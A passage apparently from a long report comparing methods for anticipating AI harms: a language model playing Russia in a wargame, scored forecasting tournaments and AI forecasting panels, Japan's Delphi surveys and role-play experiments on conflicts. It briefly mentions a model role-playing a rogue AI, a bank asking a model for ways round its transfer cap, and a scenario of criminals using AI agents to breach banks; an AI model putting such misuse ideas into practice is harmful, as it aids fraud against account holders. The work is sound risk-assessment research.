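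The model applied a consistent mix of military, diplomatic and economic pressure over five turns. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic oil and staged media footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. This divided the NATO players, as a good human opponent would have tried to do. Some wanted to keep pushing, while others feared losing the public argument.

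Experts on Russia found the model too calm and logical. It never made a direct nuclear threat or a sudden, disproportionate move, and it increased pressure in steady steps whatever NATO did. It also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. It gave thin reasons for its decisions, which made its intentions hard to interpret.

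The instructions explain some of this, because they rewarded caution by penalising escalation and included no profile of Vladimir Putin's temperament. Wolfe also suggests that models trained on large amounts of text tend towards reasonable, consensus-style answers. The test cannot separate these causes, because it was a single game with one set of instructions and no human team playing Russia for comparison. ChatGPT 4.0 was also already old, so a newer model might get more facts right.

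Wolfe proposes adding triggers, such as a greater appetite for risk after a humiliation. This might make the model's portrayal of Russia more realistic, but the designers would then be deciding when Russia acts rashly, which is something they might want an opponent to reveal. Human players can also misjudge the people they represent, and only comparisons with real conflicts can show how often they do.

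Nobody played a rogue AI in RAND's exercise. A language model could take that role, and it might produce moves that a person would not think of. But its behaviour would be weak evidence of what a real system would do, because a model trained on many stories about rogue AIs may simply imitate one of them.

Murray and colleagues' five simulated experts disagreed less than their human ones, and a thousand games against one model could likewise show less variety than games against many people. The bank could still ask a model for 200 ways round its transfer cap and have its fraud team check each one. But if 150 of them involved cloned voices, that would not show that three-quarters of real fraudsters would use one.

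## The case for scored forecasts instead

The imaginary bank could play a thousand games against a language model without learning how well it predicts what real fraudsters would do. Critics of scenario methods consider this lack of feedback the central fault. People get better at a task when they find out how they did. If a scenario contains no dated claims, its writers never find out, and their employer can't tell which of them to listen to next time.

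The psychologist Philip Tetlock has made the best-known version of this argument. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. If the event does not occur, the forecaster can say that it almost did, or that it still will. The threatcasters who warned in 2017 of "careless destabilization" by AI could use the second defence indefinitely.

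Tetlock's remedy is to ask a definite question with a deadline, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Forecasters state a probability, revise it as news comes in, and receive a Brier score once the answer is known. Two camps that disagree about a danger can answer the same questions, and the one that keeps scoring worse will find it harder to explain away its errors.

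### What the tournaments found

Tetlock's first large study, published in 2005, collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. But Tetlock had promised them anonymity to get them to take part, so they had little to gain from being right.

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, had five research programmes compete at forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, the team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the team's experiments during the tournament. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training. The training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened,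 average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers put the best 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into separate teams.

The table shows average second-year Brier scores for forecasts made at different points while a question was open. This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, so someone who always said 50% on yes-or-no questions would score 0.5.

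| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as untrained people working alone were in the last week. Their accuracy also didn't fall back towards the average in their second year, as it would have if they had just been lucky.

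In the first year, volunteers who learned to imagine more possible futures forecast better than people with no training but worse than those who had studied probability instead. Scenarios therefore seem to help forecasting somewhat, although Tetlock's earlier experiments found that they could also distort judgement.

Tetlock and colleagues credit training with an improvement of about 10%, and teams and prediction markets with roughly another 10%. Better ways of combining forecasts improved on a plain average by 35%. The project's best methods beat the plain average of forecasts from untrained people working alone by 60%.

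Some of this gain came from pushing the group's average away from 50%. Suppose ten people each say 70%, each with a different piece of evidence. Together they know more than any one of them, so the group should be more confident than its members. One simple adjustment is to square the odds, which turns 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, or about 84%. But if everyone relies on the same evidence, this makes the group overconfident. The bank's five experts on voice cloning gave a median of 10% when the true chance was 30%, and squaring their odds would have produced about 1%.

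Researchers still dispute how much training and teamwork helped. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalysed the tournament to estimate people's underlying ability. It found that, after controlling for other variables, the effects of both shrank, vanished or in some cases reversed. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6–11% over four years of tournaments, though Tetlock and Mellers were co-authors. Differences in skill between people look better established. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), covering more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants, found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time.

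The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, whereas a threatcasting story is set ten years ahead. *Long range subjective probability* tested forecasts over decades, using questions from 1988 and 1997 that nobody could fully score until 2022. Those questions were about national borders and which countries had nuclear weapons, both of which change far more slowly than AI.

Scored forecasting has better evidence behind it than scenarios do. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, fp21's review of more than 100 books and articles, found strong support for scored forecasting and little for scenario work and similar methods. The review calls the weak support for scenarios "a yellow light, not a red one", because people in the field have shown so little interest in testing their methods.

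### Predictions that nobody checks

Intelligence officers have more reason than most people to track their accuracy, because making predictions is their job. But Hetherington and Dear report in *Assessing Assessments*, a Royal Air Force journal article, that British military intelligence did not record how often an analyst or team was right. Instructors marked students mainly on delivery and plausibility and wrote many exercises without a right answer, which rewards persuasiveness.

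The UK's public warning about terrorism had a similar fault. The threat level at the time was "severe", meaning that an attack was highly likely. On the military's scale, "highly likely" means a 75–85% chance, but the warning gave no period. If it meant an attack within a day, Britain should have suffered attacks on at least 270 days a year. A warning that covered a decade would almost certainly have proved correct.

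Scoring forecasts can also show that analysts predict well. The psychologist David Mandel compared Canadian intelligence predictions with events and found the predictions very accurate, possibly because they covered only the next 6 to 12 months. Hetherington and Dear think the electronic records of recent British operations would allow a similar study, though they suggest that outsiders do it because intelligence staff may not have time.

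### How forecasters did on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the answers to the first 38 of the survey's 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to AI achievements that later happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
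|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The people with the best records did worst on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both expected far more progress than occurred in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that continued the current trend. The group's median was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat that rule either.

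The institute's monthly panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public has made the same mistake. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel's median forecast was that models would score 33% on a coding benchmark at the end of 2030. Models reached that score soon after the survey closed.

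Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked his own forecasts and those of the panel, AI researchers and company leaders. Only the company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September.

People who follow AI closely have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey, most of whom had worked on or studied AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on one coding benchmark and underestimated it on a cybersecurity benchmark, where they expected 62% and models reached 82%.

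These errors are a good reason not to defer to superforecasters about AI, but they aren't a reason to stop scoring forecasts. GO-Science's "AI Disappoints" scenario also described slower progress than actually occurred. Nobody can measure how wrong GO-Science was, because it didn't give the scenario a probability.

People who find an error in their forecasts may still correct it by too little. The panel raised its expectations of AI's impact between mid-2025 and spring 2026, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. Before the survey had closed, METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours.

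### From capability to harm

In biology, forecasters have made opposite errors about what AI can do and how much damage it will cause. In the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, so the median expert's higher estimate already applied.

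Forecasters made the opposite error about the laboratory trial with 153 novices. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with language models would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Superforecasters came closest, with 16%, and virologists were furthest away, with 40%. Because experts underestimated the test results but overestimated the trial results, scoring only one set of forecasts would give a misleading picture of their judgment.

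The panel now forecasts harms directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026. The figures are the experts' median forecasts.

| Question | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050? | 62% |
| Will AI cause a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2050? | 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid |
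| Will the US, UK or EU restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030? | 50% |
| How much cybercrime loss will people report to the FBI in 2031? | $46 billion if progress is slow, $70 billion if it is rapid |

Experts gave even odds that the smaller event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. That implies a chance of roughly 31% by then (0.62 × 0.5). The question has the same flaw as the definition of catastrophe in the MIT-led Delphi study, because it counts a crash that kills 50 people the same as $100 billion in losses. But it has a date and a threshold, so the forecasts can be scored.

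### What scoring cannot reach

Forecasters can only answer questions that someone has thought to write. The imaginary bank did not foresee forged payslips, and superforecasters would not have helped, because nobody would have asked them about payslips.

Even a good question can fail to cover the event it was written to forecast. On 12 June 2026, two days after the panel's survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The directive did not count because the panel's question was about restrictions on a model's first release, and these models were already out. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people, but OpenAI dropped that category, so the question could not be answered.

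Wording can also mislead the people who report the answers. The panel's members predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, and the average was 23%. The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. As a forum post objected in November 2025, the two are different, because someone certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the post and its report.

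Forecasts of rare catastrophes are harder to score because there are almost no outcomes to check them against. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a terrible epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. The chance of ten years without one is 97% if the first is right and 86% if the second is. Ten such years would therefore barely favour the first forecaster, even though their estimates differ by a factor of five.

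A good record on questions that resolve quickly also doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 scored questions had almost no correlation with people's views on the long-term risks. AI forecasters don't solve this problem either. In the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading models gave estimates between 1.5% and 7.5% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, and nobody can yet tell which estimate is most accurate.

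A published warning may also prevent the harm and so look like a mistake. Hetherington and Dear suggest recording whether anyone acted on each prediction. If someone did and the harm didn't appear, that action would count in the prediction's favour. Forecasters can also give one probability for the harm if defenders act and another if they don't. In the virology study, experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if companies and governments also adopted two safeguards. But only one of those situations can occur, so at least one of the estimates will never be scored.

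### Scenarios for the questions, forecasters for the probabilities

The two approaches have different weaknesses, so several researchers now combine them. A scenario team imagines how a harm could happen and turns the steps into questions. Forecasters, ideally people who did not write the scenario, then supply the probabilities. The panel does part of this when it describes slow and rapid AI progress and asks for forecasts in each case. The questions in the AI Digest survey also help track a view of the future similar to the one in the published scenario *AI 2027*.

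The bank could do this with its "Open season" story, in which criminals use AI agents to find flaws in its software and empty thousands of accounts. The probabilities below are invented.

| Question | Who settles it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By the end of 2027, will a model that anyone can download complete 16-hour software tasks with 80% success? | METR | 60% |
| 2. By the end of 2028, will the authorities say that criminals used such a model to find an unknown flaw in a bank's software and break in? | Police and cybersecurity agencies in the UK, US and EU | 40%, if the answer to 1 is yes |
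| 3. By the end of 2029, will a bank confirm that one AI-assisted attack took money from at least 1,000 accounts in a day? | Banks and regulators in the same places | 25%, if the answers to 1 and 2 are yes |
| 4. Will cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2029 exceed $50 billion? | The FBI's annual report | 45% |

The chance that the first three all happen is 6% (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25). The chance of the mass theft itself is somewhat higher, because criminals might use a stolen closed model instead. Question 4 helps catch harms that the story leaves out, since the total will rise if AI makes ordinary fraud easier. Its threshold falls between the panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress.

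If a model passes the first test but the authorities report no such break-in, the first two forecasts would each have a squared gap of 0.16. The third would go unscored because its condition was not met, so the bank should also include a version of question 3 without the condition. It should also name a second source for question 1 in case METR stops publishing the figure.

The bank would learn very little about its forecasters' skill from four answers, but 25 stories with four questions each would give it up to 100. Some questions are more useful than others. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds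 the most.

The bank could choose its questions in the same way. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance of a mass theft by 2030, and would raise this to 30% if the answer to some question were "yes". If she thinks "yes" has a 25% chance, she must lower her forecast to about 3% after a "no" to be consistent (0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 3.3% = 10%). Either answer would change her forecast, so the question is useful. If she would stay at 10% whatever the answer, the bank can leave the question out.

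Getting probabilities used to be the expensive part, because a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI has largely removed that obstacle. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters in July 2026, though it had last collected the humans' forecasts in 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters did better than the best ten bots, but not by a statistically significant margin. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts "if" questions first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, and two of the bank's four questions are of that kind.

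## How accurate these methods have been outside AI

Nobody can score a forecast for 2029 until the year is over, so anyone choosing a method now has to look at how older exercises turned out. Most of the exercises researchers have checked were about technology, such as satellites and cancer drugs. Few of the forecasts included probabilities, so the researchers mostly counted how many came true.

### Japan's national surveys

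Japan has an unusually long record of expert forecasts. Since 1971 its government has run a Delphi survey about every five years, asking experts when they expect particular advances to arrive over the following 30 years. The first covered 644 topics, including a worldwide system for booking transport and large hotels, which the experts expected by 1980.

About 20 years later, Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) checked 530 of the 644 topics. According to NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey*, 64% had come true fully or partly. The choice of topics probably raised this figure, because NISTEP included the topics that experts had expected to come true before 1991 but seems to have included later ones only if they had already come true. If, for illustration, 100 of the 530 were such later topics, the share without them would be 239 out of 430, or 56%.

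*Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes a larger check that followed in 2009. Twelve expert panels set up for the ninth survey rated topics from the first five surveys as fully, partially or not realised. They rated about 70% as fully or partially realised. A topic counted as partially realised if some of its contents had come true, or if it had come true from some points of view but not others.

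The panels did not compare predicted years with actual ones, because it was often hard to say exactly when something had happened. A forecast could therefore count as a full success even if the advance arrived 15 years late.

*Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, by the Japanese research organisation the Institute for Future Engineering, shows how far each survey's forecasts had come true roughly 20 years later.

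| Survey | Year of check | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of forecasts that fully came true fell from 28% to 10%. If partial successes are included, the share did not decline, and it was higher in the fifth survey (68%) than in the first (64%).

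The experts had not necessarily become worse at forecasting. The institute points out that later surveys asked more often whether a technology would come into widespread use. Widespread use depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so the panels often chose "partly". Later surveys also asked fewer easy questions. Topics that experts expected within a fairly short time made up 24% of the first survey but less than 2% of the fifth.

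The institute later checked 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys, including 147 from the fifth that the 2009 panels had marked as not realised. According to *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), the institute's researchers first looked for press releases and news reports, then sent the topics they could not settle to a network of experts. Panels of people with forecasting experience made the final decisions. The share judged fully or partly realised was again about 70%. Searching for published evidence is more reliable than relying on a panel's memory, but the problem of partial credit remained.

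The predicted dates for some topics were far off. In 1977, experts expected that by 1993 there would be a practical way to stop cancer from spreading. The date was later in each subsequent survey that Yokoo lists, and experts in the ninth expected general use in 2032. But they expected cloning to take longer than it did. In the sixth survey, just before the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, experts predicted that scientists would be able to clone livestock from body cells in 2015.

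Yokoo thinks the method contributed to the cloning error, because a median can hide the forecasts of the few experts who see a breakthrough coming. Life science as a whole also moved faster than the experts expected. In the fifth survey, they did not expect 46 of the life-science topics to come true until after 2010, but 29 of those had at least partly come true by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics came true early.

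### Two smaller Delphi panels

In the 1970s, researchers asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to review their own forecasts. Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, reports that the forecasts proved over-optimistic and that many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. This harsh verdict is more convincing because people have a reason to judge their own work generously. But the review took place less than a decade after the forecasts, so it may have been too early to judge the longer-range ones.

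A Finnish study of illegal drug forecasts is the closest of these studies to AI misuse, because drug dealers, like fraudsters, adapt to the people trying to stop them. Between 2009 and 2011, a panel of drug experts predicted what Finland's drug situation would be in 2020. *Delphi method applicability in drug foresight* (Lintonen, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions with official statistics, surveys and measurements of drug residues in wastewater.

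| What the panel expected by 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| More drug use | It rose |
| Wider public approval of drug use | It rose, but slowly |
| More lenient treatment of users | Enforcement moved in this direction, though the law did not change |
| Marked growth in new synthetic drugs | No marked increase |
| No agreement on prices | Prices stayed surprisingly stable |

The panel predicted trends already under way better than it predicted which drugs would become popular. This is a serious limit for anyone trying to anticipate misuse, because they need to know what is about to change. However, *Drugs foresight 2020*, the original study, predicted more misuse of medicines, and misuse of the opioid buprenorphine did increase.

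The experts also correctly warned that organised crime would take over more of the import and wholesale trade, but Lintonen and colleagues note that the warning did not help anyone stop it. The warning would still count as a success for the method in a simple tally of correct predictions.

Lintonen and colleagues conclude that such panels can be fairly accurate at least ten years ahead. That seems reasonable for broad trends, but their evidence comes from one panel in one small country, and they mostly compared directions of change rather than amounts. Someone who had assumed that drug use would keep rising would also have got the main prediction right.

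### Lists of future inventions

Other checks cover forecasts that did not come from Delphi panels. The best known covers the 100 "very likely" innovations listed in *The Year 2000*, the 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight people from a range of scientific fields rated each innovation. They used a scale of 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") and 5 ("What?"), according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016). An innovation counted as a hit if its average rating was 2 or lower.

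About 45% of the forecasts on the list passed. The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes and widespread business use of computers. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, but less than about half were in every other field. Albright attributes this to trends that were visible in 1967, when computers were steadily becoming cheaper and more capable. He advises forecasters to look for similar trends today. AI has had such trends too, yet the forecasters of 2022 still underestimated its progress.

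Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. If they had given every innovation a 90% chance and 45% had come true, their Brier score would have been about 0.45 (0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9²), worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. Muehlhauser admits that they may have meant something weaker, since they also said they were not trying to predict "any particular aspect of the future". He still thinks overconfidence is the most likely reading, because a separate list of "less likely" innovations included some that Kahn and Wiener might have rated as high as 83%.

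Checks that compare methods are more useful for choosing between them. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, but experts predicted a larger number of events that came true. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods for predicting when.

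For a risk register, this suggests asking experts which risks to include and using trend data, where they exist, to estimate how soon those risks might occur. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. This is compatible with the over-optimism of the 1969 panel, because the comparison leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts, those of events that never happened and so have no date to compare.

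Military forecasters appear to have done better. In the 1990s, several writers predicted which weapons and equipment armies would have by 2020. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, asked experts to judge these forecasts using public sources and reported an average accuracy of 0.76. They found that accuracy differed greatly between technologies for gathering and processing information and those meant to have physical effects.

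An average of 0.76 could result from every forecast being about three-quarters right, so it does not mean that 76% of the forecasts came true. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), Kott and Perconti themselves give the figure as "76% or better", depending on how an accurate forecast is defined. Both used to hold senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, and they recommend such forecasts for managing military research.

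### Role-play and real conflicts

Experiments by Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, are the closest thing to an accuracy test of wargaming. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) begins with a New Zealand electricity company that had its executives play the managers of rival generators in 1999, before a change in the market. The rivals' behaviour in the game was so far from what the executives expected that they ignored it, but one manager later told Green that the game had "already foretold the future".

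Green tested the idea on real conflicts whose outcomes were known, disguising many of the details so that participants would not recognise them. In the role-plays, each student was given a role, such as a union negotiator, and read a description of the dispute. Groups of students then acted it out until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within about an hour, and matched their result to a list of possible decisions. Other students and experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, read the same material and chose the decision they thought most likely without acting out the dispute.

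*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combines the results for eight conflicts. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners, over pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
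| An appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company's bid for a smaller one | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel managers, over investment in new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee and her manager, over a pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria, over river water in 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and hospital management, over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
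| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

Role-play was right twice as often as either group of forecasters. The most common role-play result was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. Game theorists with more than five years' experience did no better than newer ones. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong (2004) also tested experts other than game theorists on eight conflicts and found that these experts' unaided forecasts were little better than guesses.

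The benefit of role-playing seems to come from the interaction between the players. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, asked naval postgraduates and students to imagine themselves in each party's position before forecasting the outcomes of nine conflicts. This did not improve their accuracy, while groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. A security manager who tries to think like a fraudster may therefore learn less than one who has a colleague play the fraudster and respond to her moves.

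Role-play can be useful even when its most common result is wrong. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) describes a royalty negotiation between a publisher and a society of forecasters. Role-players cancelled the contract 42% of the time, while people using their own judgement put the chance of cancellation at 12%. The real negotiation ended in cancellation. Both methods were wrong if scored only on their most likely outcome, which was agreement. Role-play did much better on squared error, with 0.34 against 0.77 for judgement, though a single negotiation is weak evidence.

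### Criticisms of the experiments

Eight conflicts are a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain these results. If role-play and game theory were equally good, role-play would be more accurate on all eight only about once in 256 tries. However, Green did not choose the conflicts at random, and nobody knows how well they represent other disputes. On three of them, the students did much worse than guessing, which suggests that the real outcomes were surprising. Armstrong checked whether such cases had favoured role-play in the first study, and found that its advantage over unaided judgement was about the same for easier and harder conflicts.

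Other critics thought Green had chosen conflicts that did not suit game theory, so he added three of the kinds that game theorists had written about. The game theorists improved from 26% to 39% on these, but role-play still reached 63%. Green concedes that the game theorists do not seem to have built formal models, so he tested their knowledge more than game theory itself. A student's blog post, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), reports the economist Gary Bolton's objection that people need game theory to design a good role-play.

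The list of possible decisions is a bigger problem for anyone using the method to forecast. In six of the eight conflicts, researchers compiled the list after the conflict had ended. A forecaster would have to think of the right outcome before anyone could choose it. The experiments therefore do not test Schelling's claim that an opponent can supply ideas the analyst lacks.

Even the correct answers were open to dispute. Green asked five people to rate how well each option matched what had happened. In three conflicts, most of the raters thought that no option matched completely. Role-play scored best in two of these, the conflicts over nurses' pay and river water. Green also compared the methods by how useful the raters considered each forecast, on a scale from 0 to 10. Role-play averaged 6.6 and the game theorists 4.3, barely above the 4.1 expected from guessing.

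The research also comes from a small group of researchers. Of the 158 role-play forecasts in Green's first paper, 119 came from earlier work by J. Scott Armstrong and his colleagues. In Armstrong's own review of that earlier work, 56% of 143 role-play predictions were right, compared with 16% of 172 predictions by unaided experts. Armstrong also told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. He then published a favourable assessment of it and later became Green's co-author. Green's later experiments gave similar results with new conflicts, which strengthens the evidence, but a team with no stake in role-play should repeat them.

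The results are encouraging for using wargames to predict how a few known parties will settle a dispute. An AI company could use role-play to predict how a regulator would respond if the company refused to withdraw a faulty model. Fraud is harder to role-play because the bank does not know who the fraudsters are, how many there are or what they can do.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The success rates were 76% for military forecasts, 70% for Japan's surveys, 62% for role-play and 45% for Kahn and Wiener. Ranking them would mean very little, because each rate depends on a different rule for success.

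The way partial successes are counted can greatly change a survey's score. After 20 years, Japan's fifth survey scores 10% if only full successes count, 39% if each partial success counts as half, and 68% if partial successes count fully. Albright's rule, which averages the ratings of eight judges, can also give odd results. If seven judges had rated a forecast "Okay" and the eighth "Oops", the average would have been 2.25 and the forecast would have failed. If four had said "Bingo" and four "Not Yet", the average would have been exactly 2 and the forecast would have passed, although half the judges thought it had not happened.

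Vague wording gives judges even more discretion. Kahn and Wiener forecast new techniques for keeping physically fit, a description that almost any exercise machine could meet. In Japan's fifth survey, experts expected AI that mimics the brain's thought processes in 2017. The panels decided that this had partly come true by the end of 2009, although computers could not yet sustain a sensible conversation.

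Strict wording can understate how much forecasters got right. In 1987, Japanese experts expected that by 2001 people would read electronic newspapers delivered by satellite or broadcast signal. The panels counted this as a failure, although people were by then reading newspapers on the internet.

The judges also knew what had happened, so they could easily read a vague forecast as a description of the present. One remedy would be to mix the real forecasts with plausible invented ones and not tell the judges which were which. If the invented forecasts scored 50% and the real ones 55%, the results would be little evidence of forecasting skill.

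Easy items raise a score for a similar reason. Suppose a list has 60 developments with a 90% chance of happening and 40 with a 10% chance, and any informed person could tell them apart. The list will score about 58% on average (54 + 4 hits) without special insight. Muehlhauser makes this point about Kahn and Wiener's list of 100 innovations, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought each one was. The Japanese figures also lack such a baseline. Green's experiments at least have one, because he gave the same conflicts to people using other methods. This makes his 62% more informative than the 76% for military technology.

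### From technologies to harms

Most of these studies test whether a technology arrived. For a harm to occur, someone may also have to misuse the technology, or it may have to fail where the failure matters, and existing protections have to be too weak. For example, a panel in 2015 might have given an 80% chance that software would be able to clone a voice from a short recording by 2025. If the chance that fraudsters would then use it to beat a bank's telephone check was 30%, the chance of the harm would be 24%. A panel with an excellent record of predicting whether technologies arrive might have no skill at predicting whether they will then cause harm.

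People also respond differently to the two. Companies and governments spend money to develop a cancer drug or a better solar cell, so a forecast that one will arrive may encourage the investment that produces it. They spend money to prevent fraud. The Japanese panels recorded reasons for failure such as technical difficulty, cost and lack of demand, but not deliberate efforts to prevent the event.

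Being wrong about how something will happen can also matter more when the forecast is about a harm. Someone who expected newspapers to arrive by satellite could still read the news when it came over the internet, but a bank that prepares only for cloned voices is no safer from forged payslips.

Apart from the Finnish panel, forecasts about nuclear weapons are the closest thing to a long-range test of predicting a danger. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Philip Tetlock's team reports that specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, up to 25 years ahead. But a country usually needs many years and large facilities to build a bomb, while a criminal can start using a new AI model the day it is released.

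None of these studies covers threatcasting or scores scenario planning itself, since Albright scored Kahn and Wiener's list of inventions but not their scenarios. Muehlhauser suggests comparing those scenarios with the real world of 2000. He thinks a close match would be modest evidence that the method is useful, although a mismatch would not show that Kahn and Wiener had forecast badly, because they did not present the scenarios as likely. It is too early to fully test the 2017 threatcasting workshop on AI, because its stories are set in 2027, but researchers could already check the milestones that groups set for 2018–2022.

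## What past exercises said about AI harms and what happened

The period covered by the 2017 workshop's scenarios has a year left, but an earlier threatcasting workshop set its stories in 2026, and several other exercises named AI harms that should have appeared by now. Comparing these scenarios with what happened requires a rule, because a generous judge could find some truth in almost any of them.

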